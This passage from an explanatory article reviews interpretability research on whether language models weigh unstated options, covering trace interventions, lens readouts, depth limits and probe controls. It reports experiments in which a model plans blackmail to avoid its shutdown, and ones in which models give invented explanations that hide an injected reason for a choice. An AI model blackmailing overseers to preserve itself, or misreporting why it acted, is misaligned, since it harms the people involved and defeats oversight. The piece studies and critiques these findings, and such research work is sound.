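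A second experiment gives a sense of how much a single reason can affect a more ordinary decision. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers grouped similar sentences across thousands of traces and measured how the probability of "yes" changed when one appeared. Even the strongest effects were modest. The probability fell by 5.9 percentage points in one case when the model noted that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish, and rose by 7.5 points in another when it remarked that the question was only whether to interview him.

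A sentence's effect on the choice isn't always obvious from its wording. "So maybe he's overqualified" reads like an objection, but for four of the eight résumés it raised the chance of an interview by about one percentage point. The model may go on to answer the objection, or may have been about to write something worse about the candidate. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" in 99% of cases but had almost no effect, because earlier sentences had already determined the answer.

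### Inserting an alternative

The most direct evidence on alternatives comes from a third experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which they added sentences to a model's reasoning that might discourage it from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. Each sentence expressed an alternative option, consequences, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question about the current approach. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different trace of the same model. For comparison, they let the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations in which it expressed the intended meaning itself.

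The inserted sentences hardly changed the final decision, while the model's own sometimes eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely. The researchers also checked the text right after each insertion to see whether the model had changed its plan:

| Source of the sentence | No visible effect (blackmail) | Change of plan (blackmail) | No visible effect (whistleblowing) | Change of plan (whistleblowing) |
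|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| The model's own continuation | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence led to an immediate change of plan almost as often as one the model generated. The difference in final decisions must therefore arise mostly later in the trace. According to Macar and colleagues, it arises because handwritten sentences fit badly into the text, so the model ignores them or soon returns to its previous plan. After the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this", for example, one trace continued to discuss Kyle's keycard.

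The examples suggest another explanation. The handwritten sentences are general remarks that would fit almost anywhere, while the model's own sentences are about what it has just written. In one trace, the model wrote that it might be able to get Kyle's passcode through the woman he was seeing. It then wrote "However, that's speculative", and turned to emailing the board about the strategic risks of the shutdown. That objection applies to a particular plan, which alone could make it more effective than a vague doubt.

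The examples of "alternative options" are vague too. Some, such as "So maybe a different approach" and "Let me consider a different approach", suggest looking for an alternative without naming one. "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess" does name an option, but it is listed under "pause". The paper charts the six kinds of sentence separately and reports that the model's own sentences outperform inserted ones, but it doesn't state the size of the effect for alternative options. The experiment is therefore better evidence about prompting a model to look for alternatives than about the effect of weighing a specific one.

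The pattern doesn't hold on maths problems. There, handwritten sentences had no visible effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the model's own sentences, and they changed the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on the surrounding text.

### Hints that change which alternatives appear

The prompt can also influence which alternatives the model writes down. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

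They then transplanted the trace into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and let the model continue 100 times from each point. The more of the trace they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase is expected, since any reasoning toward B should make B more likely as it goes on. But the increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint affected the answer through many small choices about which facts to recall and what to question.

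One of those choices is whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. A model that reconsiders less often will probably write fewer alternatives, and someone reading the trace couldn't tell that any were missing. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning" and describe it as real but biased. However, the experiment tested the effect of a hint, and the researchers didn't count alternatives directly.

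### Injected reasons, and whether models acknowledge them

A trace can also influence an answer through text that the model didn't write. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models 50 questions, each requesting a list with a highly predictable item, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let the model continue. The sentence gave either a plausible reason (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or an extreme one (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans).

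The study used 45,000 generations, 15,000 without an insertion and 30,000 with one. Without an insertion, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing and checked whether it acknowledged the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Still lists the item, plausible reason | Still lists the item, extreme reason | Acknowledges the plausible reason | Acknowledges the extreme reason |
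|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The study provides strong evidence that text in the trace can change an answer, but little evidence that the model evaluates that text. The inserted sentence combines a reason with an instruction and offers no alternative for the model to assess. The models also don't seem to have judged the reason on its merits. Hatred of humans is a much worse reason to omit Einstein than concern about pseudo-science, yet it made DeepSeek-R1 omit him more often. The extreme version also repeated the instruction in capital letters, which may explain the difference.

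When asked the follow-up question, models that didn't acknowledge the inserted reason often made up another, such as having wanted a range of scientific fields. A statement about how a choice came about, like the assistant's remark that it considered migrating tonight, is newly generated text, and it can be wrong even when the real influence is written in the trace.

The low rates should be read with some caution. The researchers required a model both to restate the reason and to link it to its own decision, so they describe their figures as lower bounds. They also report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for each run with an insertion, but in many of DeepSeek-R1's runs the item was still on the list, so there was no omission to explain. Qwen3-235B acknowledged the plausible reason in most cases, so concealment isn't universal.

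### Decorative steps and false "aha" moments

Some written steps seem to have no influence at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step "decorative" if it contributes very little to the model's answer, and "true thinking" if it has a causal effect. They alter the numbers in a step slightly, force an answer, and see how the probability of the model's original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

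necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

The second comparison is for steps that duplicate earlier work. Suppose a model calculates that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, then confirms this by another method. Altering the second calculation may not change the answer, because the first still supports 8. But if the first calculation is wrong and the second raises the probability of 8 from 10% to 70%, the second calculation has a sufficiency of 0.60 and a score of at least 0.30.

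Across eleven models, low scores were common. On the competition problems in MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, so we can't divide a trace into a real part and a decorative part.

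Some of the low-scoring steps are alternatives. The study's classification includes "alternative route", for steps with phrases such as "another way", though calculations made up most of the total. One example is almost the same as the case above. After finding that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, the model proposes multiplying the percentages first, and that step gets a very low score. These are again alternative methods, and the study doesn't report what share of all written alternatives is decorative.

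An "aha moment" is a point where a model stops, often with the word "wait", and checks its work. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the check was correct but had no effect. After they altered the numbers in the earlier steps, the model answered wrongly even though the intact check contained what it needed to get the right answer. This is stronger evidence than a small effect in the original trace, because the check should have mattered once the earlier steps were wrong. In a post about an earlier version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that about 12% of self-checking steps in one model and 21% in another scored below 0.005. Most scored higher, but 0.005 is a very low threshold.

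The method also has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in forced answers. In the hexadecimal problem, the model noticed the conflict between 19 and 20 more than 20 sentences before explaining it. A check that starts a longer investigation would score poorly if the model had to answer immediately. The altered numbers are also artificial, and a model that recognises one as an error and disregards it will seem to have ignored the step. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as approximate and focused on mathematics.

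They also tried to make models use steps the models had ignored. They took the average difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at an ignored self-check. At the most effective layer, this steering corrected about 51% of the answers that had been wrong despite a correct check. The text of the trace did not change, so whether a written check affects the answer depends partly on how the network processes it. Steering increased attention to the targeted steps by 193% on average, but attention may not fully explain the effect. In a related test on a Qwen model, steering made the model follow an altered step in 55% of cases, while directly increasing attention to the step did so in only 6%. For a Llama model on the same problems, directly increasing attention worked in 25% of cases and steering in 18%.

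## Options compared inside a forward pass

When Zhao and colleagues steered a model into using a check it had ignored, the check already appeared in the trace. In the strict case of internal consideration, the model must compare the options entirely within a single forward pass, without using the trace. Researchers have found parts of this process in several models, mostly in tasks far simpler than the engineer's.

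### How one vector can hold two options

Concepts in a network usually correspond to directions in the space of activations. Suppose direction t stands for migrating tonight and direction s for migrating on Saturday. One vector can contain both:

h = 0.6 t + 0.5 s + everything else

A later layer can recover the amount of each option by taking the dot product of h with t or with s. If the two directions are perpendicular, neither option affects the other's reading. A vector with 4,000 entries has room for only 4,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones, which work well as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. It makes the readings slightly less accurate. If the dot product of t and s were 0.1, the reading for tonight would be 0.65 instead of 0.60.

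Later layers can then strengthen one option and weaken the other. Suppose attention adds the information that the backup failed, which lowers tonight's amount from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves Saturday's at 0.5. A feed-forward unit computes the difference, 0.2, then adds it to Saturday's amount and subtracts it from tonight's, giving 0.7 and 0.1. A second layer with the same unit makes them 1.3 and −0.5, a gap of 1.8. If the final scores equal these amounts, Saturday's probability is 86%, compared with 55% for a gap of 0.2. This circuit is invented, but a feed-forward network can easily compute it.

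The order of the text restricts where a comparison can happen. If the engineer asks "Should I migrate tonight or on Saturday?", the vectors at "tonight" cannot draw on "Saturday", because attention covers only the current and earlier positions. The network can compare the two options only at "Saturday", where the vectors can draw on the earlier "tonight", or at a later token such as the question mark.

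But a model can sometimes anticipate an option. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a long list of animals one word at a time. After "shark" alone, its activations already pointed to "whale" and "ocean". A question about tonight might likewise activate a representation of the weekend before the engineer mentions it.

### Rhyme words chosen before the line

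The best-known example of options held in activations comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes a couplet whose first line describes a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". They built a more interpretable copy of the network from features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

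When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they suppressed "rabbit" and inserted "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The words before the ending also changed, so the line still made sense.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that clearly shows this influence on earlier words. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model's activations contained "fight", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations led the model to write "morning" instead of "coming" and end the line with "light".

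So a model can have two candidate endings in its activations at the same position, and changing them changes what it writes. This meets our first condition for consideration, presence, and partly meets the third, that a different internal result would change the choice. We still lack evidence that the model evaluates the candidates. It may have switched to "habit" only because that was the next strongest rhyme, without comparing how well the two words suit a line about a carrot. A changed-merits test could help settle this. An experimenter could rewrite the first line so that "habit" made more sense than "rabbit", keep the rhyme, and check whether the balance between the two features shifted before the second line began.

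### The path a model did not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives in a task where some options are objectively better than others. They trained models built like the smallest version of GPT-3 to find a path through a graph from node 1 to node 2. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order. A simplified one might be:

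5–2, 1–8, 9–4, 1–7, 6–3, 4–2, 7–5, 1–9, 8–6

Two paths are correct, 1–7–5–2 and 1–9–4–2. The path 1–8–6–3 is a decoy that starts at the right node but never reaches the goal. The model has to write only one correct path. The researchers asked whether, before it writes anything, its activations also carry information about the other one.

Activations over a whole prompt contain far too many numbers to compare directly, about 590,000 on average for short paths. The researchers trained a second network to compress them into one of 256 codes, and converted the paths to codes too. They then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

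I(A; B) = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

The result is zero if the two codes are independent. The study uses only graphs the model solved and reports the information about the unused correct path divided by the information about the decoy.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
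| Predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt contains the edges of every path, so a network that only stored the graph should carry about as much information about the decoy as about the unused path. A ratio of 7.60 suggests that the network has already worked out which paths reach the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that, on short paths, the prompt's activations carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect if the network worked backwards from the goal. In our example, a backward search would find the unused path as a by-product of finding any path, since it would go from 2 to 5 and 4, then to 7 and 9, and would never reach 8 or 6.

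The study interprets the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 as a sign that information about the alternative weakens as paths get longer. That may be right, but the two ratios are not on the same scale, so the drop is limited evidence for it. The researchers coded each short path as a whole, but for long paths they measured each node separately and averaged the results. According to the paper's appendix, the short-path graphs also had two decoys each and the long-path graphs only one. Comparing models within a column is safer, and in both columns the more accurate model has the higher ratio.

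This experiment did not intervene on the activations, so it doesn't show that the information read from them affects the model's output. It also differs from the engineer's question, because the two correct paths are equally good and the model has no reason to weigh one against the other. The model should reject the decoy, but its activations contain less readable information about the decoy than about the correct paths. Migrating tonight, with a failed backup, resembles the decoy more than it resembles a second good path. If models handled it the same way, they might reject a bad option by never developing it, which would leave little for an experimenter to find.

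### Answers that lead in the middle layers and then lose

Another way to look for competition between answers is to check which one the network would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens does this by applying the network's final readout to that layer's activations. Hu, Lepori and Franke used it on 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025). They chose questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is the state's largest city, and a whale is a mammal but looks like a fish.

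At each layer they computed the correct answer's lead:

lead = log P(correct answer) − log P(tempting answer)

From this they derived two measures. "Change of mind" is the correct answer's largest deficit at any layer, minus any deficit that remains at the end. If the lead falls to −2.0 in the middle layers and finishes at +1.5, the change of mind is 2.0. If the lead instead finishes at −0.5, the change of mind is 1.5. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

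Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting answer than for control questions such as the capital of France. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the big city in its middle layers and the capital later. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the big city throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout. However, change of mind was not higher for tempting answers in a test of gender stereotypes or in judging whether arguments were valid, and mid-sized models showed larger changes of mind even without a tempting answer.

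Hu and colleagues describe this as competitor interference, by analogy with people who think of Chicago first and then correct themselves. They also report that measures taken across layers helped predict how hard people found the questions, beyond what the final output predicted. But two answers can change places without any comparison between them, even if each score depends only on its own evidence. "Chicago" may score well early because it often appears near "Illinois", and "Springfield" may rise once later layers retrieve the capital.

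To show that one answer holds the other back, an experimenter would have to weaken "Chicago" in the middle layers and see whether "Springfield" rose sooner. The logit lens also assumes that middle layers represent words the same way the last layer does, an assumption that is least accurate early in the network. Hu and colleagues got similar results with a corrected version of the lens on the models that had one available.

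### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a readout that avoids this assumption. It starts from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when someone nudges each number in another. Here, the nudge is to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the researchers measure its effect on the final layer at the same position and all later ones:

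J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

They averaged over 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they apply this matrix and then the network's usual final steps:

readout = softmax( W × norm( J_ℓ × h_ℓ ) )

The "norm" step rescales the last vector, and the matrix W then turns it into a score for every token. If J_ℓ left the vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging matters because in a single prompt an activation might promote "Saturday" for reasons specific to that prompt. The average keeps what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

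The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, so researchers can write to activations as well as read from them. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each direction an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest alone:

h_new = h + V × (swapped c − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, and c gives the amount of each. An activation with 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" would end up with 0.1 of "spider" and 0.9 of "ant".

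The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

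The "ant" direction might already have partly encoded the answer "6", so the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They took a representation of the intermediate concept that didn't rely on the lens and split it into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they held the lens directions fixed.

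### The workspace claim

The paper compares these directions, taken together, to a global workspace. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them for reasoning and report. The paper claims that some of Claude's activations have a similar function, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

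The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Claude evidently used information about the language in all three tasks, but only the first two depended on the part of that information the lens can read.

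In another test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy fell most on questions with an unstated intermediate step, dropping almost to zero under the heaviest version of the treatment. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were barely affected. On a set of school mathematics problems, the removal did much less harm when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written text doing work that the activations would otherwise have to do. If so, a model that discusses tonight's migration in writing may need to hold less of the comparison internally.

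### What the lens shows about competing options

Most of these experiments concern a single hidden fact, but a few come closer to a choice. In one, the prompt contained a history of Claude's choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made Claude either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. By the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in the activations reversed Claude's choice in both versions.

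This is good evidence that an unwritten decision drives the answer, but weaker evidence that the model compared options, because the lens mainly shows the chosen strategy. A simple rule of repeating what worked and switching after a poor result would produce the same readouts.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on the Anthropic paper, describes an experiment that gives more evidence about the rejected option. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a passage about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France. Researchers then told Claude to name either the implied concept or a different one of the same kind. When they removed "France" from the later layers they tested, Claude became less likely to say it under both instructions. When they removed it from the earlier ones, Claude could still name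 France, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often when told to name another country.

The network apparently needs an early representation of France to avoid it, so this is the clearest case here of a rejected option contributing to its own rejection. But the model rejected France because of an instruction in the prompt, not because of France's merits. An experiment closer to the engineer's question would remove "tonight" from the early layers and test whether the model then recommends it.

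A preference can also persist in the activations after the reply has started to favor the other option. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and then wrote the start of its reply for it, picking the option it liked less. Immediately after this opening, the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than after an opening that picked the preferred option. Claude didn't write the objection in its reply, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the imposed option.

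At any one position in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions are typically active, together accounting for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, but many directions can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far appeared in the readout at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from a single category, nearly all of the 80 words in it appeared after the first few items. The middle layers might therefore easily hold two dates at once. But words Claude had not yet read appeared too, so finding "Saturday" and "Sunday" together might mean only that the model is representing days of the week in general.

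The network also tends to settle ambiguities quickly. The researchers fed it blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

input = (1 − α) × (vector for country B) + α × (vector for country A)

In the early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, with depth scaled from 0 to 100, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, switching sharply at some value of α. The countries were two readings of one word, and only one could be right. By contrast, two dates that the prompt mentions separately have their own positions, so the network doesn't need to choose between them at that stage.

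Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, had asked for evidence of this kind. According to the theory, information enters the human workspace all at once or not at all, and competing contents keep each other out. In their first draft, they wrote that the Anthropic team had yet to show this, and proposed presenting stimuli of varying strength to see whether the response jumped. They later added the results on blended countries, but still concluded that such entry "remains to be fully demonstrated". They wrote the commentary over several rounds of exchange with the Anthropic team, which ran some of its experiments in response to their questions, so it isn't a fully independent review.

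They also doubt that 25 active directions mean 25 separate thoughts, and suggest that the contents may be closer to a single state of mind. If so, the network may have to process tonight and Saturday one after the other, at different layers or positions, and combine the results later. A related test gives this some support, since Claude could hold two concepts at the same position but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also holding an unrelated concept.

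A more basic limit for our purposes is that each of the lens's directions corresponds to a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the observer has to recognise that they belong together. "Migrate the database tonight" would break up in the same way. The words in the readout are also unordered, so if it contained "tonight", "Saturday" and "risky", we couldn't tell which date the model considered risky. In a blackmail scenario like the one Macar and colleagues used, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution" before Claude had written anything. Those words fit a model that is planning blackmail about as well as one that has recognised the possibility and will refuse.

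Interventions are also less reliable when readings are weak. The researchers made the same swap across 16 kinds of question, for example replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been faint in the readout. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model ignored an option, since the model may have represented it in a form the lens can't capture.

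### How many steps fit in a forward pass

The limit on serial depth mentioned earlier rules out a long unwritten deliberation in one forward pass, so even a perfect readout could not reveal one. Intermediate results have to be computed one after another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answered without writing any steps. In the readout, 21 reached the top at around layer 71 on the same 0–100 scale, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

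In a network with L layers, a chain of unwritten steps can be at most L layers long, however many positions the network uses. Each token that the model samples and reads back can start another L:

longest chain ≤ L × (number of sampled tokens read back + 1)

Suppose a migration needs a new server, the server needs a licence, the licence needs a signature, and so on for ten links. A four-layer model that can follow one link per layer has followed four by its last layer. Adding 100 meaningless dots to the prompt doesn't help it get further, because layer 4 at the last dot reads the output of layer 3 at the earlier dots, and that output reflects at most three steps. If the model writes down what it found at the fourth link, the next pass can start from there and reach the eighth. If it writes down that result too, a third pass can finish the chain.

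A step here means one layer's work, and a layer can do a lot in parallel. If the links are in a convenient order in the text, the first layer might join them in pairs, the second join the pairs into fours, and so on, so that four layers cover 16 links. Comparing options is even easier to divide up. If dates are compared in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, eight dates need three rounds and 1,000 need ten. The depth limit therefore hardly restricts how many options a model can compare without writing, but it does restrict how far the model can follow the consequences of each option when every consequence depends on the one before.

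William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved general versions of this limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) shows that a family of circuits with a fixed number of layers, known as TC⁰, can do anything a transformer can do in one pass, assuming the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision. Most computer scientists believe that, once the input is long enough, such circuits can't solve some problems that a computer can solve step by step in reasonable time. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that adding blank tokens lets transformers solve every problem that TC⁰ circuits can solve, but no others.

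*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) examines how what a transformer can compute depends on the number of intermediate tokens it writes, relative to input length. If that number grows only logarithmically with input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to input length, the model can, for example, track the state of any machine with a fixed number of states, which a single pass probably can't do for every such machine. With a polynomial number of tokens, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume small changes to the standard transformer design.

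These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the network stays the same size. They also concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, which training may never find. So we can't use them to determine whether a particular model can compare two dates in one pass. They explain why a model working through a long chain of consequences has to output intermediate steps, unless it has a shortcut.

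### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Writing a result down as a token can lose information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector it came from has thousands of entries. If that vector supports "Saturday" more than "tonight", sampling still picks only one word. The support for "tonight" remains in the key-value cache, but it is available only to layers above the one that computed it. To avoid this, some researchers feed the vector itself back into the first layer.

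In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues call their version Coconut. At certain points the model skips the readout and uses its last-layer vector as the next input. The researchers trained GPT-2 on written reasoning and gradually replaced the written steps with such vectors. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a route through a network of made-up categories, Coconut was 97.0% accurate, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school mathematics it was less accurate than written reasoning, at 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

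To see what the vectors contained, the researchers made the model switch back to words after one or more of them and measured the probabilities of the possible next categories. After the first vector, several branches had substantial probability, and the model narrowed them down later. The researchers compare this to a search that explores many branches in parallel. A probability is weak evidence that a model has weighed an option, but ProsQA requires the model to reject branches that don't lead to the answer, and higher accuracy suggests that keeping several open helped.

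Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) worked out how this could happen in *Reasoning by Superposition*. They constructed a two-layer transformer in which each vector is a sum of the directions for all the nodes it has reached so far:

vector after c steps = (1 / √n) × sum of the directions of the n nodes reachable within c steps

In our earlier graph, the starting vector contains only node 1. The first step adds 7, 8 and 9, the second adds 4, 5 and 6, and the third adds 2 and 3. The vector now contains the goal, and the model has not committed to a path. The construction needs as many steps as the longest of the shortest paths in the graph. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes words, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

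The proof shows what such a model can do, but other models may treat blended vectors differently. Claude settled on one country when it received a blend of two, which suggests that a model trained only on ordinary text, without Coconut's special training on fed-back vectors, might also drop one of the options in such a vector.

Designs like this blur the distinction between written and internal consideration. A fed-back vector starts another full pass through the layers, as a written word does, but nobody can read it as a sentence, and it can represent tonight and Saturday together. By the definitions used here, weighing the dates this way is internal consideration, spread over many passes. To remove tonight from the model's reasoning, an experimenter would have to find its direction in each vector and subtract it, because there would be no written passage to delete.

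## What shows that an unwritten option was weighed

Suppose the assistant recommends migrating on Saturday and writes nothing about tonight, but a probe can predict from its activations whether migrating tonight would lose data. This is evidence of content, meaning that the activations carried information about the rejected option. To have weighed tonight, the model must also meet two other conditions: computation, meaning that the network compared tonight with Saturday, and causal guidance, meaning that the result helped produce the recommendation. Sion argues in *Before the Choice* that each of the three needs its own evidence.

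Content can exist without any computation at the time of the choice. Some reinforcement learning agents store predictions of which situations tend to follow which, and use them to choose flexibly without simulating a particular future. A language model could likewise have learned to associate failed backups with lost data, and the association might appear in its activations whenever someone mentions a failed backup. An experimenter could show computation by making the consequences harder to work out, say by adding steps to the chain of events, and checking whether the activations change to match. Showing guidance requires changing the information and checking whether the choice changes accordingly.

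Even showing that a transformer's activations represent an option is hard, because a probe is also a trained model and may work out the right answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

| How the probe could succeed | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It memorises labels | It learns that requests naming a certain server are risky | Train the same kind of probe on random labels |
| It picks up a fact from the prompt | The message contains "backup failed" | Predict the same thing from the text alone |
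| It infers the fact from the choice | Models mostly recommend Saturday when tonight is unsafe | Give the text-only predictor the model's choice as well |
| It works by elimination | There are two dates and the model chose Saturday, so the rejected one is tonight | Identify the chosen option, then name the other |

### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random label, so that "run" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. ELMo could not have learned the made-up labels, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

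selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe, the simplest kind, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling of these words, so its high score on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

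A control with random labels can detect only the shortcut it was designed to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a reasoning trace would succeed. Activations from early in the trace succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising positions alone. The paper therefore used two controls. One gave all activations at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they were detecting more than position.

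The method also assumes that activations contain nothing that would help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. The paper's method, which uses prompts to extract information, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, making it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. However, another of the paper's experiments suggested the opposite.

### Information that is present but unused

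A probe may pass all these controls and still detect something the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing information from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer, and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

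| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The probe easily identified where phrases start (guessing would score 59%), but removing that information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removal.

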